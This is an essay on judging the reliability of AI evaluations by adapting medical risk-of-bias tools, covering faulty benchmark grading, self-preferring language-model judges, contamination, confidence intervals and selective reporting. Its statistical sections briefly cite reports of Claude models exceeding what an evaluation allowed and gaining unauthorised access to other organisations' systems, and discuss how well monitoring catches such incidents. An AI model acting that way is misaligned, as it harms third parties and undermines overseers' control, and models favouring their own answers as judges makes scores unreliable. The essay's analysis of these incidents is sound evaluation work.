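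Faulty grading also occurs in benchmarks that test skills other than bug fixing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for tests of AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It separates task validity (an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested) from outcome validity (the score correctly reflects success). Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

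| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serve customers | An agent that does nothing passes every task that is impossible by design | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
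| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operate a browser | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low |

Some customers in τ-bench request things that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that never does anything therefore scores 38%, slightly more than the 35% achieved by an agent built on GPT-4o. This is a flaw in the benchmark, but an agent that looks up the rules and refuses the request should pass these tasks. A real agent's score is inflated only by the tasks it passes for the wrong reason, which account for at most 38 points.

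An appraiser can check whether an agent benchmark reports what an agent that does nothing would score, as every such benchmark should. Dan and colleagues confirmed that an empty patch fails all 642 of their tasks and that the official solution passes all of them.

The OSWorld fault is the closest AI evaluation comes to the problem in question 3.4. A ten-year risk prediction needs ten years of follow-up, but a grader can mark a model's answer at any time without affecting the result. The time between writing a test and running it can matter, though. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. Correct work therefore got no credit, a fault that question 3.1 already covers.

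Question 3.2 applies to AI evaluations, although applying identical rules to every model can still put some at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%, a loss that a model avoids if it happens to use the expected format.

### Language models as judges

Question 3.3 can't be applied literally to AI evaluations, because a grader has to read the test question to mark the answer. The grader shouldn't know who wrote the answer, though. Hiding the names is a reasonable precaution with human graders, but it isn't enough with language models, which tend to prefer their own answers even when they aren't told which ones are theirs.

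Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four families answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then ranked the answers from first to eighth without being told which model wrote each one. Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. Revealing the names reduced this preference by 0.094 positions.

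Judges may prefer their own output because its style is familiar. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style by having ten models judge selections from a fixed list of story requirements instead of written text. Under blind judging, the preference disappeared. Scores rose when selections were labelled as the judge's own and fell when they were labelled as another's, even if the label was false. Hiding the source therefore removes the effect of labels but not that of style. It is unclear why real model names had the opposite effect in the medical study.

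Ansari and colleagues compared each judge with other judges, so we can't tell from their results which judges were right. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used instruction-following and coding tasks that a program can check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own.

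The size of self-preference varied widely. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overrate its own work as that of unrelated models, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so such errors were rare. On HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, yet several judges overrated their own answers less often than other models'. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to favour models from their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone.

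Self-preference is therefore a risk, but an appraiser can't assume it in every case. An appraiser could reasonably answer "probably no" to question 3.3 when the only judge belongs to the same family as the model under test. A panel of judges from several companies is better, though Pombal and colleagues found that panels reduce the bias without removing it. The judges on a panel can also share a weakness. In an experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite, model judges gave long answers high marks even when the researchers had paired those answers with unrelated questions. The most useful evidence is a comparison of the model judges' marks with human graders' marks on a sample of the same answers.

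### The Alberta tool

*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* does not adapt PROBAST+AI, which it judges inapplicable to studies in which people ask a language model questions and mark its answers, because PROBAST+AI is for prediction models. Reviewers of such studies had been making do with other tools. One review of 168 studies used a scale for non-randomised medical studies, which it acknowledged was a poor fit, and rated 40 of the studies at low risk of bias.

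The new tool, AQAT:RoB, has five domains with nine parts between them:

| Domain | What the assessor judges | Nearest PROBAST+AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Their source, selection and any editing | 1.1, 1.3 and 2.2 |
| Reference answers | Their source and selection | 3.1 |
| Model answers | How many the model gave, and which ones the researchers marked | None |
| Evaluators | Their selection and blinding | 3.1 and 3.3 |
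| Outcomes | The choice of performance measures | 3.1 |

Eight of the nine parts have at least a rough counterpart in PROBAST+AI, so the Alberta team's objection applies more to the wording than to the ideas. Some of the team's guidance is more practical than PROBAST+AI's. They recommend asking evaluators afterwards whether they could tell which answers came from AI, since the style may have revealed it. They also point out that doctors are suitable judges of accuracy but patients may be better judges of empathy.

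A panel of 19 people rated a draft of the tool in May 2025, and 16 participants settled the wording at a meeting two days after the survey closed. Four doctors with no training in the tool then tried it on 16 studies chosen at random from 319, with two doctors assessing each study. They agreed on 82.8% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.63, narrowly passing the thresholds the team had set in advance.

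At that stage the tool also included ratings of reporting and conflicts of interest. During peer review the team moved both from the rating to a list of additional considerations. They reasoned that poor reporting leaves an assessor unsure about bias but does not cause it, and that separate checklists are better for assessing reporting. They thought a conflict of interest may predict or lead to bias but is not a distinct way for bias to arise. The whole panel voted for the change.

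Agreement rose to 86.1% and kappa to 0.70 when the team left out the two domains. The paper's abstract reports these figures, but they come from the same 16 studies, so they don't show that assessors got better at using the tool. The percentages imply that the doctors had agreed on only about 73% of ratings in those two domains.

The reasoning about conflicts of interest also applies to model reports, up to a point. An appraiser who knows that a company tested its own model should look for specific faults, such as a lenient judge or tasks chosen to favor the model. The appraiser can find these faults only if the report discloses enough, and many reports don't.

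Assessors agreed least often about model answers, matching on 11 of 16 studies (68.8%, kappa 0.30). Sixteen studies are too few to be sure of the true level of agreement, and the team calls this domain experimental. It is also the only domain with no counterpart in PROBAST+AI. A language model's answers vary, so researchers who mark only its best attempt will overstate what users normally get. Assessors might agree more often on a narrower question, such as whether the researchers marked every answer the model gave.

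## Judging the statistical analysis

Reviewers of covid-19 models found more problems in the analysis domain of PROBAST than in the other three combined. Outsiders can also check the analysis more easily than any other part of an AI evaluation, sometimes with just the score and the number of tasks. The table shortens the seven questions that Moons and colleagues ask about the analysis in an evaluation, gives a possible AI version of each, and adds an eighth question.

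| No. | PROBAST+AI | AI version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | More than apparent performance? | Did the tasks play no part in training the model? | Transfers |
| 4.2 | Reasonable sample size? | Were there enough independent tasks to support the claim? | Transfers |
| 4.3 | Missing or censored data handled appropriately? | Did refusals, crashes and timeouts count in a way that suits the claim? | Transfers |
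| 4.4 | If the researchers corrected for class imbalance, did they evaluate on uncorrected data? | Does the mix of cases match real use? | Needs rewording |
| 4.5 | If they split the data, did they avoid leakage? | Is there evidence that the test material was not in the training data? | Needs rewording |
| 4.6 | If they used resampling, did they repeat every development step? | Did the evaluators choose prompts, software and settings without using the reported tasks? | Needs rewording |
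| 4.7 | Performance evaluated appropriately? | Does the measure match the claim? | Transfers |
| New | | Does the report include every run that could have supplied the headline score? | Addition |

Questions 4.4 to 4.6 all begin with "if", so an appraiser who took them literally would answer "not applicable" for most AI evaluations. That would be a serious mistake with 4.5. Medical researchers often split one dataset into a training part and a test part, so 4.5 is about whether anything leaked between them. Benchmark developers usually write their test separately from anyone's training data, so there is no split, but the test can still end up in the training data.

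### Leaked test material

Dan and colleagues describe a repair to SWE-Bench Pro in which blocking leaked solutions made one model lose 186 passes and gain only 15. Random variation between runs would produce about as many losses as gains, so a split this uneven is practically impossible by chance.

That leak was on the web, so the evaluators could close it. They can't remove test questions from a model that has already learned them. If a share c of the tasks leaked, and the model solves those at rate q and the rest at rate p, then

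score = (1 − c)p + cq

Suppose a model can solve 60% of tasks it has never seen, but a fifth of the benchmark leaked and it solves 95% of that part. Its score will be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, which is seven points too high. Adding more tasks from the same source would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error, because a fifth of the new tasks will probably have leaked as well.

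The usual check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. However, a fall could be due to chance. If a model scores 80% on 500 old questions and 74% on 200 new ones, the six-point drop has a margin of error of about seven points. The new questions may also be harder. Evaluators can test for this by giving both sets to people, or to an older model trained before either set existed. If the older model also drops by six points, contamination is probably not the explanation.

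A benchmark can avoid some contamination by changing its questions. Ulurmak and Kurban give the example of LiveBench, which draws on recent sources. A benchmark's age is only a weak clue to contamination. They cite an analysis of 60 benchmarks in which 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. Older benchmarks may be saturated more often because their questions have had longer to leak, or because models have had longer to get better at answering them.

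For question 4.5, an appraiser should look for dates, private questions or a comparison with fresh ones. A statement that the developer "removed benchmark data" from training is some evidence, but it is weaker if the report doesn't explain how, because translated copies or forum posts discussing the answers may remain. If the test is public and the report doesn't mention contamination, the accurate answer is "no information".

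### How many tasks are enough

Even a test with no leaks gives a slightly different score each time evaluators draw a new set of tasks. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about eight points either side of the score. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true pass rate.

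| Tasks | Standard error at a score of 80% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 7.0 points | ±13.6 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | ±1.8 points |

The first row uses the size of Anthropic's private test on biological weapons in the Claude 4 report, and the third uses the size of SWE-bench Verified. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

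These margins assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work the claim covers. They rarely are, so the margins are better read as minimums. The margins also don't account for contamination or faulty grading. But a reader who cares only about these exact 100 tasks can ignore the error from sampling tasks and needs to know only how much the model's results vary from run to run.

The formula works badly near 0% and 100%, where it can produce impossible values. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026), a review of 247 studies, uses a similar approximation in its subgroup analyses and warns that some of its intervals may extend beyond the range of possible scores. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, stays between 0% and 100%.

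For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the evaluation allowed in nine of 43 runs (21%) in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Wilson interval for that rate is wide, from about 11% to 35%, but even its lower end is too high for the behaviour to have been a rare accident under those conditions.

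Mythos 5 would not necessarily behave this way a fifth of the time elsewhere. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The result also became public because something had gone wrong, and rates noticed because they are high tend to be lower when measured again.

PROBAST+AI treats sample size awkwardly. Moons and colleagues say that imprecision must not be confused with bias, yet question 4.2, on sample size, is part of a risk-of-bias rating. For AI evaluations, it would be clearer to report imprecision and risk of bias separately. Readers can allow for the imprecision in a score of 80% ± 14 points from 33 well-chosen, well-marked tasks, but not for the bias in a score from a leaked test of 2,000 tasks.

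Many reports don't give an interval. Only 16% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers can still calculate a rough interval if the report gives the number of tasks.

### Related questions and repeated attempts

The formula above counts every task as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a test has 100 questions, but they come in 20 groups of five, each group about the same document. A model that misreads a document will probably get several of its questions wrong. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

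design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The test gives about as much information as 33 independent questions, and the standard error rises from 4 points to 6.9. Evaluators who have the individual results can calculate a clustered standard error directly. They add up each group's deviations from the overall average, square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the total number of questions.

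The health-care review faced a similar problem because many of its studies reported several results. It sensibly reduced each study to one value per topic and resampled whole studies to estimate uncertainty. Otherwise, a study with many results would have counted as many studies.

Repeated attempts at the same task also add less precision than they seem to. On a test of 100 tasks, a model might always solve 70, never solve 10, and solve the other 20 half the time. Its average score is 80%, and one attempt per task gives the usual standard error of 4 points. Ten attempts per task reduce it only to 3.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 attempts as independent would report a standard error of 1.3 points.

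Repeating each question is still useful for measuring how consistent a model is. *Best Practice*, guidance by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network), recommends several trials per question and notes that a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, where they should in theory be identical.

The nine-in-43 result for Mythos 5 has the same limitation. Anthropic describes the model's assignment as a single cybersecurity challenge. If all 43 runs used that challenge, the interval of 11% to 35% estimates how often Mythos 5 would overstep on repeats of it, but the runs provide very little evidence about other challenges.

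### Comparing two models

When two models take the same test, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks (80%) and model B solves 380 (76%). Treating the results as unrelated gives the four-point difference a margin of 5.1 points, so B might really be the better model. The results task by task tell a different story:

| | B passes | B fails |
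|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 355 | 45 |
| **A fails** | 25 | 75 |

The models did equally well on 430 tasks, which therefore can't show which is better. The evidence comes from the other 70, where A won 45 and B won 25. If b and c are those two counts, then

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

This comes to 1.7 points, which gives a margin of 3.3. The difference is now 4 ± 3.3 points, which is fairly good evidence that A is better on tasks like these. Readers can't do this calculation from the two percentages alone, so developers should publish the four counts or, better, the result for each task.

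The number of tasks matters even more when events are rare. Suppose one model takes unsafe actions in 3.1% of test scenarios and another in 3.3%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need roughly this many independent scenarios per model:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

The average rate p is 3.2% and the difference is 0.2 points, so n ≈ 16 × 0.032 × 0.968/0.002², or about 124,000. (The 16 is rounded up, and a more exact calculation gives about 122,000.) With 1,000 scenarios per model, the margin of error for the difference would be 1.5 points, more than seven times the difference itself.

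Giving both models the same scenarios would help. If about half of each model's unsafe actions occurred in scenarios where the other model also failed, around 63,000 scenarios would be enough. But generating them automatically might not work, because thousands of variations on a few hundred situations are not independent.

That effort is unnecessary because a difference of 0.2 points would hardly affect any decision. A reader can treat the two models as having similar rates on this test. About 20 scenarios per model would probably be enough to detect a much larger gap, such as 3.1% versus 39%.

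Some model reports mention uncertainty when they compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its election-integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but "within the margin of error". The test therefore could not distinguish the models, but this does not show that they are equally good. The same summary also describes Opus 5.5's rate of harmless responses to single requests as slightly lower, but does not mention a margin of error.

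Long reports also contain some differences due to chance. If two equally good models take 40 unrelated tests, about two will show a statistically significant difference, and there is an 87% chance of at least one. An appraiser should be wary of a report that highlights a single surprising improvement among dozens of results.

### When a test finds no failures

Safety evaluators often report that a model never did something. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n.

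A model that refuses 100 out of 100 harmful requests may therefore have a failure rate as high as 3%. Evaluators would need 300 refusals in a row to lower that bound to 1%, and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. Even 1% may be too high if people can keep trying. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts against a 1% failure rate has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, so evaluators should state how many attempts a safety claim allows for.

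A rate can look very low because of what the evaluators counted. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts one type of unwanted behaviour at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one job. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, a job with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing the behaviour, if it were equally likely at every step. Both figures are correct, but the chance per job is more useful to a customer who hands over whole jobs.

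The 3/n bound also assumes that the evaluators notice every failure. If their monitoring catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Researchers can measure the catch rate by planting known failures, but they seldom have many real failures to test the monitoring on.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. No formula applied to the scanned transcripts could have accounted for the missing ones.

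Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four out of four is weak evidence that the search catches every such incident. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the lower 95% confidence bound on the actual search's catch rate is 47%.

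Dividing four by 481 million would also give a misleading rate of unauthorised access for Claude, because the model probably had no opportunity for it in most of those transcripts. The rate should be based only on the occasions when unauthorised access was possible.

### Refusals, crashes and timeouts

Question 4.3 applies well to AI evaluations. Suppose a model passes 72 of 100 tasks, fails 18, and leaves 10 unfinished because of crashes. Leaving out the 10 gives a score of 80%, counting them as failures gives 72%, and counting them as passes gives 82%. Reporting all three scores shows readers how much this choice affects the result.

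Leaving out unfinished tasks is usually the worst choice, for the same reason that medical reviewers object to dropping patients with incomplete records. Crashes are more likely during long tasks, which are usually harder. If 10 of 100 tasks crashed, the remaining 90 would probably be easier on average than the original 100.

The best way to handle an unfinished run depends on why it didn't finish. If the evaluators' own software crashed, they should rerun the task, and do so for every such crash, whichever model was being tested. A timeout is like a censored observation in medical statistics, where a study ends before the outcome is known. The model might have finished with more time, so the result is a failure if the claim is about performance within the time limit, but unknown if the claim is about whether the model can do the task at all.

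Refusals count as successes in a test of whether a model declines harmful requests and as failures in a test of whether it completes ordinary office work. In a test for dangerous knowledge, they are closer to missing data, because a refusal does not show whether the model knows the answer. The cautious approach is to calculate the score twice, counting refusals first as wrong answers and then as correct ones. If the model is below the danger threshold both times, the refusals don't affect the conclusion.

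### Tuning on the test

Medical researchers estimate overfitting by resampling, which means rebuilding a model on many random selections of patients and seeing how its performance changes. Some choose their predictors using all the patients and then resample only the final step. Question 4.6 is meant to detect this mistake, which hides much of the overfitting.

Retraining a frontier model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so the original question is of little use. But AI evaluators can make much the same mistake by trying several prompts on a benchmark and reporting the best score. The AAIMES Network calls the failure to use separate data for choosing the prompt "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

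As a starting point, it recommends dividing the tasks into three groups. Evaluators use two to five tasks to get a feel for the model's behaviour, 70–80% of the tasks to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. They should not look at the last group until they have finished tuning.

This is good advice for a large benchmark, but splitting a small one leaves few tasks for the final score. A 100-task test would leave about 25, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points at a score of 80%. Collins and colleagues raise a similar objection to splitting small medical datasets. The guidance allows for different proportions and says the absolute number of tasks is usually what matters. With a small test, it may be better to tune on tasks from another source and keep all 100 for the final score.

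### Reporting the best run

Choosing the highest of several scores biases the result upward, even if the evaluation is otherwise sound. Suppose evaluators run ten setups, each on its own random set of 100 tasks, and every setup's true score is 80%. Each result has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the evaluators would report about 86% on average. Choosing the better of two runs adds 2.3 points on average, and choosing the best of 20 adds 7.5.

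The bias is smaller if all ten setups use the same 100 tasks, because the choice of tasks then affects them all. In the earlier example, where a model's results vary on only 20 of the tasks, the best of ten runs would overstate the model's score on those 100 tasks by about 3.4 points, which is still enough to put one model ahead of another.

When a report gives only the best of several runs, a small sample makes the score biased as well as imprecise. On average, the best score exceeds the true score by an amount proportional to the standard error, so selecting the best of ten runs inflates the score twice as much with 100 tasks as with 400. A leaderboard that lets developers test many versions privately and publish only the best one creates the same problem, and favors developers who can afford the most attempts.

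The health-care review measured the effect of a related choice, which score to use when a study had tested several models. The reviewers normally used the average, but using the best model's score instead raised the mean accuracy score from 0.73 to 0.78. Luck can't explain all of that increase, because some models are better than others. But anyone comparing the two figures without knowing how the reviewers chose them might think the technology had improved.

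Selection can also happen without a numerical score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that during testing the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how often the models succeed.

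Evaluators can also introduce bias when they fix mistakes. They are more likely to look for bugs after a disappointing score than after a good one. If they rerun only the low results, the average will rise. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to compare early results from the small exploratory set with published scores, in case the model is running in a degraded state. They can then find faults before they see the result they intend to report.

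The effect of choosing the best run depends on the claim. In a claim about how well a product performs, it makes the product look better than it is. In a test for dangerous skills, it errs on the side of caution, and a developer whose model stays below its threshold even in the best of ten runs has a stronger case. The appraiser needs to know how many runs there were, so the table has an extra question. The most convincing report would name the main analysis in advance, list all the setups the evaluators tried, and give the chosen setup's score on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

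### The measure and the mix of cases

Question 4.7 covers calibration, discrimination and net benefit, a measure that weighs correctly flagged patients against false alarms. Most AI evaluations have no predicted probabilities to calibrate, so an appraiser should look instead at how the evaluators combined the results into a score.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any attempt. If it gets five attempts and needs only one success, it will pass 92% of the tasks. If all five attempts must succeed, it will pass 1%. The first measure (pass@5) suits a programmer who can check each attempt automatically, or a criminal who needs only one to work. The second is closer to what a bank would want from a system that handles payments. Readers can't interpret a reported score of 92% without knowing which rule was used.

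Combining different measures can be just as misleading. For one comparison, the health-care review put accuracy, AUC and the F1 score on a common scale and treated them as equivalent. But an AUC of 0.73 does not mean 73% of answers were correct. Random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, but only 25% accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options. The reviewers describe this comparison as auxiliary and also summarise their results separately for each type of measure. Those separate summaries are the better figures to use.

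Question 4.4 concerns class imbalance, in which one outcome is much rarer than the other. When training a model, medical researchers sometimes add or remove cases to balance the outcomes. If they do the same with their test data, the results no longer show how well the model would work on real patients.

AI safety tests often have this kind of artificial balance from the start. Consider a filter that flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, 95% of the requests it flags are harmful. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful in actual use, the same filter will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995 out of every 100,000 requests, so less than 2% of the requests it flags will be harmful.

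A balanced test is still an efficient way to measure the two error rates, since a realistic sample of 1,000 requests might contain only one that is harmful. But it is wrong to present the 95% as what users will experience. An appraiser should look for the two error rates separately, then work out the consequences using the best available estimate of how common harmful requests are.

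## Combining the judgements into an overall rating

Appraising an evaluation's tasks, test conditions, scoring and analysis produces four domain ratings, but most readers want one overall rating. PROBAST has a simple rule for combining domain ratings into an overall rating, and medical researchers have since checked whether that rating predicts disappointing results and whether different assessors reach the same one.

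### One "high" usually decides the whole

In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021) set out the 2019 rule for the overall rating. A study is at low risk of bias overall only if all four domains are low. The overall rating is high if any domain is high, and unclear if at least one domain is unclear and none is high.

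The rule is strict because good work in one domain can't make up for a serious flaw in another, and averaging the four domains would hide the flaw. For example, if a fifth of a benchmark's tasks leaked into a model's training data, perfect grading would only confirm that the model gave the leaked answers on those tasks.

But the chance of failing grows with the number of questions, and the adapted set for AI evaluations has 20. If every evaluation had an independent 10% chance of a "no" on each question, 88% of evaluations would get at least one "no". In PROBAST+AI, Moons and colleagues make the rule less harsh by giving assessors discretion over both the domain ratings and the overall rating.

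With AI evaluations, the direction of the error can be a good reason to override the rule. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on a test of dangerous knowledge, below a threshold of 60%, but some of the questions had leaked. The leak would normally raise the score, so the 40% is biased, but the claim that the model is below the threshold still holds. The same leak would invalidate a claim that the model has expert knowledge.

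A developer appraising its own model could use this discretion to override every "high" rating it finds inconvenient. Assessors should therefore give a written reason for each override and publish the domain ratings next to the overall one.

### Predicting which results will hold up

If the rating is valid, models from high-risk studies should lose more of their reported performance when researchers test them on new patients. Venema and colleagues checked this with a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular models published between 1990 and March 2015. They first applied the full PROBAST to 102 models, 52 for stroke patients and 50 randomly selected from other conditions. Two reviewers assessed each model without knowing the validation results. After discussion, they rated 98 as high risk and four as low.

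A full assessment took up to an hour, so a group of methodologists chose six of the 20 questions for a short form that a trained research assistant could finish in about 15 minutes. The six cover how researchers assessed the outcome, how many outcome events they had per predictor, how they handled continuous predictors and missing data, whether they screened predictors one at a time, and whether they corrected for overfitting. A model that fails on any of the six is rated high risk. Among the 102 models, the short form identified 96 of the 98 that were high risk and rated none of the other four as high risk.

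Research assistants then applied the short form to all 556 externally tested models in the registry. They rated 527 as high risk, 20 as low and nine as unclear. A full assessment of the low and unclear groups changed only one rating, from unclear to high.

To measure how well each model's reported performance held up, the researchers calculated

% change in discrimination = 100 × [(validation AUC − 0.5) − (development AUC − 0.5)] / (development AUC − 0.5)

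Subtracting 0.5 from each AUC removes what random guessing would score, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 is a 50% loss. Both AUCs were available for 1,147 validations. The median change was −0.9% for low-risk models and −11.7% for high-risk models.

Differences in patients or study size could explain some of that gap. After adjusting for these and many other factors, the researchers estimated a difference of 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.6). That is a difference in validation AUC of about 0.07 for a model with a development AUC of 0.90, and about 0.02 for one that started at 0.60.

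Venema and colleagues provide good evidence that PROBAST ratings reflect real differences between models, but only 28 of the validations concerned low-risk models, compared with 1,113 for high-risk ones. Results in the high-risk group also varied widely. A quarter of its validations showed a loss of at least a third, while another quarter showed a gain of at least 2.6%. A "high" rating is therefore a poor guide to how any particular model's performance will change. High-risk models with fewer points on the short form generally lost less, so the overall label leaves out useful information.

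Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model*, ran a similar test on 18 models that predict recovery from traumatic brain injury. The published studies included 245 external validations of these models:

| Rating of the development study | Validations | Median AUC in development | Median AUC in new patients | Median change in discrimination |
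|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 139 | 0.78 | 0.80 | +8% |
| Unclear | 61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0% |
| High risk | 45 | 0.86 | 0.79 | −18% |

After adjusting for repeated tests of the same model and differences in study design, the researchers put the gap between high- and low-risk models at 32 percentage points. They conclude that poorer methods go with poorer performance in new patients, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. The high- and low-risk models performed about equally well in new patients, with median AUCs of 0.79 and 0.80, though the two groups were tested on different patients. The high-risk models stood out mainly because their developers had reported an AUC of 0.86. The rating predicted exaggerated performance claims, as a risk-of-bias rating should, but it did not identify the models that performed worse in new patients.

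The low-risk group is again a weak point, because it came from only two development studies and 127 of its 139 validations tested one family of models, IMPACT.

A larger gap for AI is that neither study shows that a rating of an evaluation would predict anything. Both teams rated the papers in which researchers developed the models, and neither rated the later external tests. They also used the 2019 tool, which mixes the quality of a model with bias in its reported performance.

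### Whether assessors agree

A rating is less useful if it depends on who assigns it. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (Langenhuijsen et al.) measured agreement between assessors and found kappas of only 0.04 to 0.26 for PROBAST's domains and −0.14 to 0.49 for its individual questions. A negative kappa means that assessors agreed less often than chance would predict.

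Experts who assessed covid-19 prediction models seem to have agreed far more closely. They worked in 27 pairs and made 2,167 assessments of 760 models. Before any discussion, the prevalence-adjusted kappa for their overall ratings was 0.82 for development studies and 0.78 for validation studies.

These results are less contradictory than they look. The covid-19 figures are for the overall rating, and those assessors also agreed less about domains and questions. Two people can disagree about which domain is at fault and still both write "high" at the bottom of the form. The choice of statistic matters too, as the 102 models in the cardiovascular study show. The two reviewers initially agreed on 90% of the overall ratings, yet their kappa was just 0.33. Ordinary kappa is

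kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For 90% agreement to give a kappa of 0.33, chance agreement must have been about 85%. Two reviewers who each rated 92% of models high would agree about that often even if they assigned the ratings at random. (The final share of 96% comes from after they had settled their disagreements.) An invented example with 100 models gives almost the same result:

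| | B rates high | B rates low |
|---|---|---|
| **A rates high** | 87 | 5 |
| **A rates low** | 5 | 3 |

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853) = 0.32. The prevalence-adjusted version does not account for how common each rating is. With two categories, it sets chance agreement at 50%, so 90% agreement gives 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80. With "unclear" as a third category, the same agreement would give 0.85. On the adjusted measure, the reviewers with the kappa of 0.33 did about as well as the covid-19 experts.

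Both statistics are worth having. In the example, A rated eight models low and B agreed about only three of them. A hospital looking for a trustworthy model cares most about those rare low ratings, and the ordinary kappa correctly shows that they are unreliable. The adjusted version can hide this problem. Two assessors who rated every model "high" without reading the papers would score 1.0 on it. Anyone testing a tool for AI evaluations should publish the table of counts so that readers can see which ratings the assessors agreed on.

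Training can help. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (2023) describes an experiment with six raters who had never used PROBAST. They first assessed 20 randomly chosen studies with only the published guidance. They then went through every question together, discussed their disagreements in two four-hour meetings, and assessed another 22 studies using a manual of decision rules for melanoma studies.

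The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that works better than kappa when one rating is much more common than the others. Agreement on the overall rating rose from 0.07 to 0.48. Agreement on the analysis domain rose only from 0.10 to 0.29, and agreement on participants and predictors hardly changed. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also warn that members of a group can learn to agree with each other and still disagree with other groups.

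Writing decision rules takes time, but the rules can soon save more time than they took to write. Tomlinson, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Common challenges and suggestions for risk of bias tool development*, reviewed 13 evaluations of medical risk-of-bias tools. In one, a team using RoB 2, a tool for randomised trials, spent 40 hours on a document explaining how to apply it to their topic. Their agreement (kappa) rose from −0.15 to 0.42, and the average time per assessment fell from 168 minutes to 41. At that rate, the team would recover the 40 hours after about 19 assessments.

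AI appraisers would need separate rules for different kinds of test, because a manual for multiple-choice exams won't cover how to treat timeouts in a coding test. Good agreement is possible without training, though. The doctors who tried the Alberta tool for chatbot studies had no training and reached a kappa of 0.63.

### When nearly everything fails

If 96% of models are at high risk, someone comparing ten of them will find all ten rated high about two times in three. The ratings may be correct, but they don't help anyone choose. A tool for AI evaluations would have the same problem if it combined 20 demanding questions under a rule that makes the overall rating high if any one answer is.

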